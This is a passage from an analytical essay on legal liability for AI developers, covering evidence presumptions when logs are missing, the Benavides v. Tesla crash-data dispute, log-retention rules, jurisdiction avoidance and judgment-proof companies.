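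| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

A developer that withholds its log could lose the whole case. The court would presume that the agent was defective. It would probably also presume that the defect caused the loss, since lost files are typical of an agent that exceeds its permissions.

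However, Article 9 covers only evidence that the developer has, so a developer that never recorded the agent's actions has nothing to withhold. The woman could still seek a presumption by pointing to an obvious malfunction or arguing that proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of the technology's complexity. These presumptions would be less helpful to the victim of an anonymous attacker who used open weights. They connect a product's defect to the damage, so the victim would probably still have to show whose model the attacker used.

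A stronger rule could presume causation whenever a developer that should have kept logs has none. Suppose a strictly liable developer faces claims worth $20 million a year, and keeping logs costs $1 million. Claimants can prove causation 70 percent of the time with the logs and 40 percent without them. The presumption would raise their chance of success without logs to 90 percent.

| Developer's choice | Expected damages | Cost of logs | Total |
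|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps logs | $14 million | $1 million | $15 million |
| Keeps no logs, ordinary burden of proof | $8 million | 0 | $8 million |
| Keeps no logs, presumption against it | $18 million | 0 | $18 million |

The developer saves $7 million by keeping no logs under the ordinary rule, but with the presumption it saves $3 million by keeping them. Logging is cheaper only if courts apply the presumption in more than 70 percent of cases without logs. If they applied it in only half of those cases, expected damages would be $13 million and the developer would still avoid logging.

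If logs would have shown that the agent caused 70 percent of the claimed harm, a developer without them pays too little under the ordinary rule and too much under the presumption. A hosted developer can avoid overpaying by keeping logs. A developer of open weights can't, because other people run its model. The presumption would in effect charge developers for open release, whether or not the release benefits society. Courts would also have to identify the model first or divide the damages. If they applied a 90 percent presumption separately to each of four developers that might have supplied the model, the four together would expect to pay 3.6 times the harm.

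### Destroyed records and records never made

American courts already penalise companies that lose or destroy evidence. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic records that a company should have kept because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable. If records are lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced, a judge can take measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company or deciding the case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

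According to Allman (2020), the rule has shifted attention from punishing the careless loss of evidence to repairing its effects. In *NuVasive v. Madsen Medical*, for example, the court refused to tell jurors they could infer the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company that lost it, because the company had not intended to deprive its opponent of it.

Intent can be hard to prove even when a company's records have become permanently unreadable. Sidley's *DoubleLine Capital LP v. Odebrecht Finance Ltd* describes a case in which the loss of physical encryption keys made an internal computer system inaccessible. The judge saw every reason to believe that the information was permanently lost and considered some sanctions justified, but she found that the plaintiffs had not shown the intent required for the harshest ones.

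These penalties may not apply to a developer that records nothing or routinely deletes its logs after a day. Such a developer has usually destroyed nothing it had a duty to keep, because nobody had complained yet. A victim could argue that running an agent without logs is itself careless, but the lack of logs usually doesn't cause the accident and only hides what did. The argument is stronger if the developer could have used live logs to notice the agent's behavior and stop it.

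Developers also need logs to fix faults, catch abusive users and sometimes satisfy insurers, so few would stop recording entirely just to weaken future lawsuits. Deleting records sooner is an easier way to reduce the legal risk, and it looks much like protecting users' privacy.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla had the relevant log in *Benavides v. Tesla* but failed to produce it for years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked down for a dropped phone. The car passed through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

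The car automatically packaged its camera and sensor data into what Tesla calls a snapshot, sent it to the company's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video of what a car detected. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla had the snapshot the whole time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its indexes for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

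The plaintiffs recovered the data because a second copy had survived. In August 2024 they obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* how a hacker known as greentheonly searched a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer. He found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. He had opposed Tesla's proposal to switch the computer on because he feared this would destroy the evidence.

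Both sides then used the data. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer emphasised that the car never warned McGee that the road was ending.

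In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' pretrial request to decide the case against Tesla or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately hidden or destroyed the data, and the plaintiffs now had it in good time for trial. She did order Tesla to pay their reasonable costs of obtaining and analysing it. Electrek reports that in a different fatal crash case, a judge called Tesla's claim that it could not find certain records "not credible" and apparently a wilful or intentional misrepresentation.

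In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Accounts differ on how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about the data. It also quoted the plaintiffs' main liability expert, who thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up." Tesla said Bloom had ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but had let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into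 Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, weak monitoring of drivers and failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for negligent misrepresentation, which left their strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla argued that its conduct after the crash was therefore irrelevant, because strict liability concerns the product and not the company's behavior. If courts accepted this, jurors in such cases would not hear about mislaid logs, and a company would face only the penalties a judge imposes for mislaying them.

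Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups predict that such awards will lead manufacturers to abandon new safety features.

Victims of AI agents will often be in a weaker position than these plaintiffs. The wrecked car contained a copy of the data outside Tesla's control, while a hosted agent's log may exist only on the developer's servers. Even with cars, Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla has tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

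### Duties to record and pressure to delete

Legislators can also require logs directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to build in automatic logging. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties generally don't cover ordinary chatbots or file-management agents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

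This delay also weakens the new liability rules. Under the preamble of the Product Liability Directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required logging function, because it then breaks a mandatory safety requirement. This would help victims when a developer never made a log. But the directive applies from 9 December 2026, almost a year before the earlier of the two AI Act dates. Even afterwards, keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because a European claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

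Privacy is a reason to keep fewer chat logs. New Jersey's A5607, the chatbot bill that would make providers liable despite all reasonable care, would also generally bar them from keeping logs for more than two years. Giella reports that the bill's model came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other advocacy groups. The limit would prevent companies from storing users' most personal conversations indefinitely, but it could also remove evidence those users need. New Jersey ordinarily gives an injured adult two years to sue, and the period for a child usually starts at 18. A 14-year-old harmed by a chatbot could therefore sue until the age of 20, four years after the provider had to delete the conversation, unless the family had taken legal action sooner. The two-year maximum also would not stop a provider from deleting the log after a week.

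A court can order a company to stop deleting logs once a lawsuit begins. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order violated the privacy of users who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but it had to keep those already saved.

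The order did not cover business customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to keep. Such agreements protect trade secrets and private information, but they leave no conversation for a court to preserve if the model later harms someone.

For agents, lawmakers could reduce this conflict by treating logs of actions differently from logs of conversations. A list of the files an agent opened, changed or deleted reveals much less about a user than a year of private chats, so a developer could keep it for as long as a victim can sue. That list would be enough to trace the lost photographs, but it would not help the family of a chatbot user, because the private conversation is itself the evidence.

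## Moving to another jurisdiction

A developer that dislikes Europe's new directive or New Jersey's chatbot bill can move its staff and servers elsewhere, stop selling in that market, or keep selling there but release products later or with fewer features. If the developer moves, the region loses jobs and tax revenue, but customers keep the product. Customers lose the product if the developer stops selling there, even if its staff stay. Delaying or trimming a product harms customers less, and it is the response AI companies have used most.

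### Why moving staff and servers seldom helps

Courts usually apply the law of the place where an accident's harm happened, not where the company is based. In the EU, *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II, generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it took place. For defective products, courts first consider the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the product was on sale there.

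Suppose the woman who lost her photographs lives in France, and the developer sells its agent there. French law governs her claim wherever the developer's engineers work. If the developer stops selling in France but continues in Spain, a Spanish designer's agent can still delete the woman's files. A court would probably apply Spanish law in that case, because the designer acquired the agent in Spain. Spain has to apply the same directive, so the developer would lose its French customers and gain very little.

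American courts also tend to apply the law of the place of injury, unless another state has a closer connection to the case. To hear a case, they must have jurisdiction over the company. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Montana could hear a claim over a crash there because Ford marketed that model heavily in the state, even though it had built and first sold the car elsewhere. A foreign company that sells only through an intermediary may have a better chance of avoiding jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey by a British company's machine could not sue the company there, because it had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted the state.

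The EU's directive closes much of this gap by giving victims someone nearer to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product can be liable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) describes a December 2024 ruling, involving Ford's Italian distributor, in which the EU's Court of Justice widened the liability of suppliers. A supplier that shares the manufacturer's brand name, such as a local sales company, can be liable as if it had made the product.

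These rules fit cars better than cloud software, which may reach European users without an importer or a warehouse. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Courts will have to decide whether that representative is also liable for accidents under the directive. If it is, it will probably demand that the developer cover its losses.

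### When a delay pays

Delaying a launch can reduce liability because the developer learns from accidents elsewhere. Suppose an AI agent would earn $6 million in profit in its first three months in Europe. If the developer waits three months, it can fix faults that American users discover and reduce the harm it expects in Europe from $15 million to $7 million. Under strict liability, waiting saves $8 million in damages and costs $6 million in profit, so the developer waits. Under negligence, a developer that has already taken reasonable care owes nothing for these accidents, so it launches immediately.

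Whether the delay is defensive design depends on what users lose. If Europeans would have gained $1 million from the agent beyond what they paid for it, waiting costs society $7 million and prevents $8 million of harm. If they would have gained $5 million, waiting costs $11 million and is a mistake.

### Where escape does work

A developer can escape liability if no court can make it pay. In September 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview answered that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Damages are harder to avoid than fines. American courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines, but most will enforce a foreign damages award if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave the defendant a fair hearing. So a company with assets in the United States can't safely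 ignore a French award of damages, though a company with assets only in an uncooperative country might be able to. A judgment is also worth little against a company set up with few assets, wherever it is.

Releasing a model anonymously protects its developer more completely, since victims can't sue a developer they can't identify. Open weights hosted abroad are nearly as hard to control. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone could still download and run its models.

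If a European company builds a product on such a model, victims can sue that company as the product's manufacturer, but they have no such company to sue when a criminal runs the model privately. Developers can use all these methods to avoid negligence claims too, but a careful developer saves more by avoiding strict liability because it would owe more under that rule. These methods appeal mainly to developers with little to lose in the market they are avoiding. A company that earns $100 million a year in Europe has no reason to leave over $20 million in damages.

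### Did doctors move to states with capped damages?

Doctors provide a better test of whether liability causes relocation than manufacturers do, because a doctor who moves to another state changes the law that will govern future patients' claims. If liability drives people away, states that cap malpractice damages should attract doctors.

Klick and Stratmann's *Medical Malpractice Reform and Physicians in High-Risk Specialties* (2007) found that caps on noneconomic damages attract doctors to a state, but only in the specialties most exposed to lawsuits. The study compared high-risk and low-risk specialties within the same state, before and after reform, so that factors attracting all doctors, such as a growing economy, would not distort the result. Caps increased the number of doctors per resident by 6 to 7 percent in the five riskiest specialties, relative to the five safest. Other malpractice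 reforms had no significant effect.

*Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa, 2007) used county records from 1970 to 2000 and found that damage caps did not change the supply of doctors for the average resident. The caps did increase the number of specialists in the most thinly populated areas by 10 to 12 percent. According to a Kellogg Insight article of the same name, these areas make up a quarter of American counties but contain only 3 percent of the population.

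Matsa argues that most doctors pass the cost of liability on to patients. The average reduction in insurance premiums after a cap was worth about as much as one extra patient visit a week, or a 1 percent increase in the fee for an office visit. Few doctors would move for that amount. Doctors in remote areas each treat more patients and so face more claims, and insurance doesn't cover the time and distress these involve. Their patients also seem more sensitive to price, so these doctors can't raise fees as easily.

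A later wave of reforms had even less effect. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2016) studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. It found no increase in the number of doctors treating patients, whether overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, except possibly plastic surgery. The estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

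Campaigners for the 2003 cap in Texas, one of the nine, said that many doctors were leaving the state before it passed and that many were arriving afterwards. *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2012) found no evidence for either claim. Malpractice payments fell by more than 75 percent between 2003 and 2009, and the largest insurer said the reforms had halved the cost of its cover. Yet by 2011 Texas had no more practising doctors per resident than Hyman and colleagues would have expected without the reform. The state's medical board had reported a surge in licence applications, but a licence doesn't show that a doctor is treating patients in Texas.

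The studies disagree partly because they count different doctors. A statewide total can hide an increase among brain surgeons or in remote counties. But Paik and colleagues looked at high-risk and rural doctors separately and still found no increase, so the period or the method must also matter. By 2002, twenty-two other states already had caps, so a new cap may have given a state less of an advantage. Hyman and colleagues also doubt Klick and Stratmann's result, because a simpler comparison of states with and without reforms gave weaker and less reliable estimates. Other researchers are more confident that caps attract doctors. In *Tort reform and physician labor supply* (2015), Helland and Seabury describe a general consensus that malpractice reform increases supply, usually among a subset of doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps have this effect only in some circumstances.

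The effect is therefore probably small and limited to people who face many claims and can't pass on the cost. An AI developer has even less reason to move its staff, since moving wouldn't change the law that governs its customers' injuries. But a developer can refuse to sell in one state much more easily than a doctor can move, because the doctor has to leave behind a home and a practice.

### European states without the defence for undiscoverable defects

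Europe offers a test of whether manufacturers avoid stricter markets, because the 1985 directive let each member state decide whether to allow the defence for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Luxembourg refused it for all products, Germany for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body.

*Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a 2004 study for the European Commission by Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, asked companies about exporting to European states with stricter liability. Of the producers that answered, 94 percent took no special measures when exporting to Finland or Luxembourg, and almost all said they had no special insurance for those exports. Insurers asked companies about sales to North America but not about sales to the stricter European states. Interviewees roughly estimated that cover for exports to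 the United States cost two to ten times as much as cover for other exports.

The study found no evidence that the missing defence had significantly hindered innovation, and Finland ranked well above the European average on most measures of it. However, Finnish companies sold much of their output abroad, where the defence was usually available. Alaimo and colleagues point out that liability depends on where a product is sold, so a manufacturer in Helsinki and one in Milan faced the same rules in each market. A country's own inventiveness is therefore a poor test of its liability law. A better test is whether foreign companies keep selling there, and they apparently kept selling in Finland.

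Producers nevertheless predicted serious damage if the whole EU dropped the defence. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave an average of 1.30 to the statement that removing it would prevent companies from innovating, while consumer groups gave −0.64. Alaimo and colleagues largely sided with the producers and concluded that the costs would be "extremely high." They expected companies to make more small improvements but fewer radical inventions. This conclusion rests on theory and on what companies said they would do, although companies' actual behaviour had pointed the other way.

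The evidence about behavior is thin as well. The researchers contacted 162 companies and producers' associations, but only 24 replied, including two from Finland and none from Luxembourg. Both countries were also such small markets that companies may have accepted the risk. The practical difference between countries was smaller than it looked, because courts had rarely considered the defence and victims in countries that kept it could often use other laws, such as Italy's rules on dangerous activities. In Finland, drug companies also financed an insurance scheme for injuries caused by medicines.

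*Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a more recent and more pessimistic estimate from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, links legal uncertainty to lower output, especially in software and other technology-intensive industries. But its measures reflect businesses' perceptions of many kinds of legal risk, so they can't isolate the effect of product liability.

### Exit threats and features withheld from Europe

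AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have left one. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. It has since opened several European offices, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

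In 2024, OpenAI gave a similar warning about SB 1047, a California safety bill for the most advanced models. It wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as "theater." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody learned whether companies would have left. The bill required reasonable care rather than imposing strict liability, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers that broke its rules.

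Companies have acted on a smaller scale by withholding particular products from Europe:

| Product | What the company did | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy; the Italian regulator had issued an order |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | Privacy; the Irish regulator had asked for more information |
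| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | Privacy; Meta blamed the Irish regulator's request to delay training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's 2024 licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed "unpredictable" regulation; its main concern was reportedly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition; Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |

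Most of these products arrived within a year, so the usual result was delay rather than exit. None of the companies blamed product liability. Privacy and competition regulators can order a company to stop, or fine it a percentage of its worldwide sales, even if nobody has been injured. A company can avoid these penalties by waiting until the regulator is satisfied. Strict liability instead makes the company pay for accidents, and a profitable product can usually cover that cost. The cases show that AI companies can treat Europe separately without much difficulty, so they could respond to liability in the same way if it became expensive enough.

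The new Product Liability Directive can't yet provide much evidence because it doesn't cover products released before 9 December 2026. A developer worried about the directive therefore has little reason to withdraw an existing model in 2026 and some reason to release a planned one sooner.

### A different rule in every state

American states could drive developers away by adopting different rules, even if no single rule is very strict. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that because developers sell AI nationwide, they have to hire more lawyers each time another state passes its own law. Large companies already have compliance teams, but small ones may not be able to meet different requirements in every state. He wants Congress to prevent this fragmentation. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from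 a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, objects that some state laws burden small developers with no ties to the state. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, also expects special liability rules for AI to favour well-resourced companies over start-ups.

Weil replies that strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it makes developers liable for harm without prescribing precautions, so it has no compliance requirements that could vary between states. He adds that the basic principles of negligence are already much the same across the country. He sees a case for a single federal liability rule, but not for blocking state laws while Congress does nothing.

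Weil's reply is persuasive on product design. Frazier's examples of ambiguous terms are "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk". Strict liability needs neither term, because the developer pays however careful it was. A developer could sell the same agent in all fifty states and expect only the damages it owes to differ.

Strict liability laws can vary in which losses they cover, who can sue, what proves causation and whether damages have a cap. A developer needs legal advice on these points to set prices and buy insurance. Weil's Rhode Island proposal would also carry over some differences between states' existing laws, because the victim must show that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This often depends on what the state counts as reasonable care.

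The cost of legal advice falls hardest on small companies under either rule. If advice on one more state costs $200,000 a year, a company that earns $50 million there will barely notice, but a start-up that earns $100,000 there will stop selling or hope nobody sues. Matsa's study of doctors suggests that the companies least able to pass the cost on to customers will leave first.

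## Developers and deployers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. If a start-up with $1 million causes $50 million of harm, it loses $1 million and its victims bear the other $49 million. The threat of higher damages doesn't affect the start-up because it has nothing more to lose, so it may make sense for it to keep selling and hope nobody sues.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit changes behavior. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society is best off if the company minimizes

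x + p(x) × H

If A is smaller than H, a strictly liable company minimizes this instead:

x + p(x) × A

A company has no financial reason to consider liability beyond what its assets can cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for therefore spends too little on precautions, and if its assets are low enough, it spends nothing. It may also take up activities it should avoid, like Shavell's hypothetical electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses.

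The problem is milder under negligence. Under strict liability, precautions only reduce the chance that a company will owe damages, but under negligence a company that takes enough precautions owes nothing even if harm occurs. Some companies that would be too careless under strict liability therefore meet the standard of care under negligence. But if a company has few enough assets, meeting the standard costs more than it stands to lose, so it takes the same precautions under both rules.

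Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does. A company that goes bankrupt loses all its assets whether or not it spent money on precautions, so its victims bear part of the cost of those precautions because less is left to compensate them.

Companies can be judgment-proof for different reasons. A start-up may have few assets because it is new. A rich company may put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns little, since shareholders, including parent companies, ordinarily risk only what they have invested. Even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not pay for an accident that cost trillions.

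Strict liability gives a careful company more reason than negligence does to move a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose the product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, moving it into a subsidiary with $20 million in assets saves the parent $4.8 million a year in expected damages. The move saves nothing under an accurately applied negligence rule, because a company that took reasonable care would not owe damages in the first place.

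### A $200 billion accident

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives AI developers better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, or do nothing. The table adds the cost of each regime to the developer's expected damages under strict liability, and then to the whole expected harm:

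| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. The developer may also release a model that it should withhold. If the model were worth $100 million to the developer and everyone else combined, the developer would release it with basic precautions, although it would do more harm than good under any of the regimes.

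Ramakrishnan believes negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. He is right about the advanced regime if courts treat it as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, instead of losing an expected $60 million with the basic regime. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, while the basic regime still has an expected cost of $60 million. The developer therefore chooses the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. The more demanding standard of care makes this developer less careful, and no rule about damages can make it worthwhile for the developer to spend $200 million, because doing nothing would cost it only $100 million.

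Whether negligence or strict liability leads to safer choices depends on the developer's wealth and on what courts require. If courts require the comprehensive regime, a developer adopts it under negligence once it has more than $30 billion, and under strict liability once it has more than $37.5 billion. Negligence therefore leads to safer choices only between those two figures. If courts require only the advanced regime, a developer adopts it under negligence once it has more than $4 billion, but under strict liability it needs more than $8 billion. Above $37.5 billion, however, strict liability leads the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, while negligence gives it no reason to go beyond the advanced one.

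A developer with more than $200 billion can pay for the whole accident, so under strict liability its costs match society's and it chooses the comprehensive regime. Some labs are worth this much. Investors who bought shares from OpenAI's current and former employees in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion. Most of that value is expected future profit, which an accident could wipe out by driving customers away, so the company might be able to pay victims far less than its valuation. But the owners still have a great deal to lose, so the example of a developer with $5 billion fits smaller AI companies better than the leading ones.

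Even a company this valuable could cause more damage than it could pay for. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. A disaster from the first release would cause $1 trillion of damage. A disaster from the second would cause $5 trillion, but that release would earn more if all went well. A strictly liable developer with less than $1 trillion would pick the second, since either disaster would bankrupt it. A developer with $2 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion more from the second release than from the first, which might deter it, but the increase in society's expected loss would be $40 billion.

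Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability may shift a company's decisions to people who worry less about risk. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy, but the lawyer can't say this under strict liability. The argument is persuasive for disasters the company could never pay for. For smaller accidents, the lawyer can still point out that every accident prevented saves the company money.

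### Handing dangerous work to small companies

In 1973 the American manufacturer Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and its emissions occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

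In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs that large companies commonly spun off dangerous work into small ones. They concentrated on hazards that cause disease long after exposure, because a small company can close before anyone falls ill. Using data on American industries between 1967 and 1980, they found that more small companies entered where exposure to liability had risen. They connected this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s and suggested that large companies' efforts to spin off dangerous work may be a significant problem.

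*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) shows that new liability can attract small companies even if every company can pay damages in full. If liability raises the cost of large-scale production enough, existing companies shrink and leave room for new ones. An increase in small companies therefore doesn't prove that large ones were avoiding damages.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 led to heavier liability, the major oil companies carried more of their own oil in American waters, Brooks (2002) reports in *Liability and Organizational Choice*. Observers had expected them to hire small shippers with few assets. Brooks points out that a contractor with little to lose takes less care, and the extra accidents can cost the company that hired it more than the company saves. An AI developer that relied on careless deployers would run the same risk if courts could still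 hold the developer responsible.

Alberini and Austin's own study compares strict liability with negligence directly. In 1987, 27 American states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, and by 1995, 40 did. The others relied on negligence. States with serious chemical spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first hid its effect. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that small companies did riskier work under strict liability, but the number of small companies did not necessarily grow, according to the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

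Spills became less severe even though some companies escaped much of the cost. This counts against the idea that judgment-proof companies cancel out the benefits of strict liability. The improvement depends on a statistical correction, though, so it is less certain than a simple before-and-after comparison would be.

### What happened when courts protected parent companies

Superfund, the federal cleanup law, also imposes strict liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary's pollution. The parent is liable if it ran the operations that caused the pollution, or if a court pierces the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that taking an active part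 in the subsidiary's general affairs does not by itself make the parent liable.

Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in some regions had held parent companies liable merely for controlling a subsidiary or being able to control it. Courts elsewhere already used a narrower test, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to compare factories, accounting for each one's parent company and the chemicals it used.

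Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose 5 to 9 percent at factories whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the others. Those factories made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their equipment and production processes to reduce pollution, but they did not produce more or hire more workers. The protection therefore reduced the care level but not the activity level, perhaps because many of the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are fixed. Most AI safety training is also a fixed cost, so a protected developer might cut it without selling more of its product.

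The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health and from those whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This fits Shavell's theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. The increase was also modest, at 5 to 9 percent. Factories polluted more without the threat of parent liability, but they kept most of their pollution controls.

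An analysis of 7,400 businesses in 67 American groups found that chemical companies also tend to place their most polluting work in subsidiaries (described in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*). The pattern alone doesn't establish a motive, since companies also create subsidiaries for tax reasons or acquire them in takeovers. The comparison of factories before and after *Bestfoods* is better evidence that legal protection changes behavior.

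### Oil drillers in Texas

Texas tried to make small companies pay for more of the damage they cause. A 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to get a bond or similar cover from a private company for environmental costs beyond their own assets. The provider charged more if a driller was financially weak or had a poor safety record.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the requirement substantially improved small companies' environmental record and reduced their production. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often afterwards, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. A general change in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

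Part of the improvement came from the drillers with the worst records leaving the market. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth. The loss of small companies was therefore at least partly what the law was meant to achieve.

Such requirements work only if the required amount is high enough. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the Bureau of Land Management identified 89 more wells on federal land that it would have to clean up because the operators' bonds were too small, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. In Texas, bonds covered only one-sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021).

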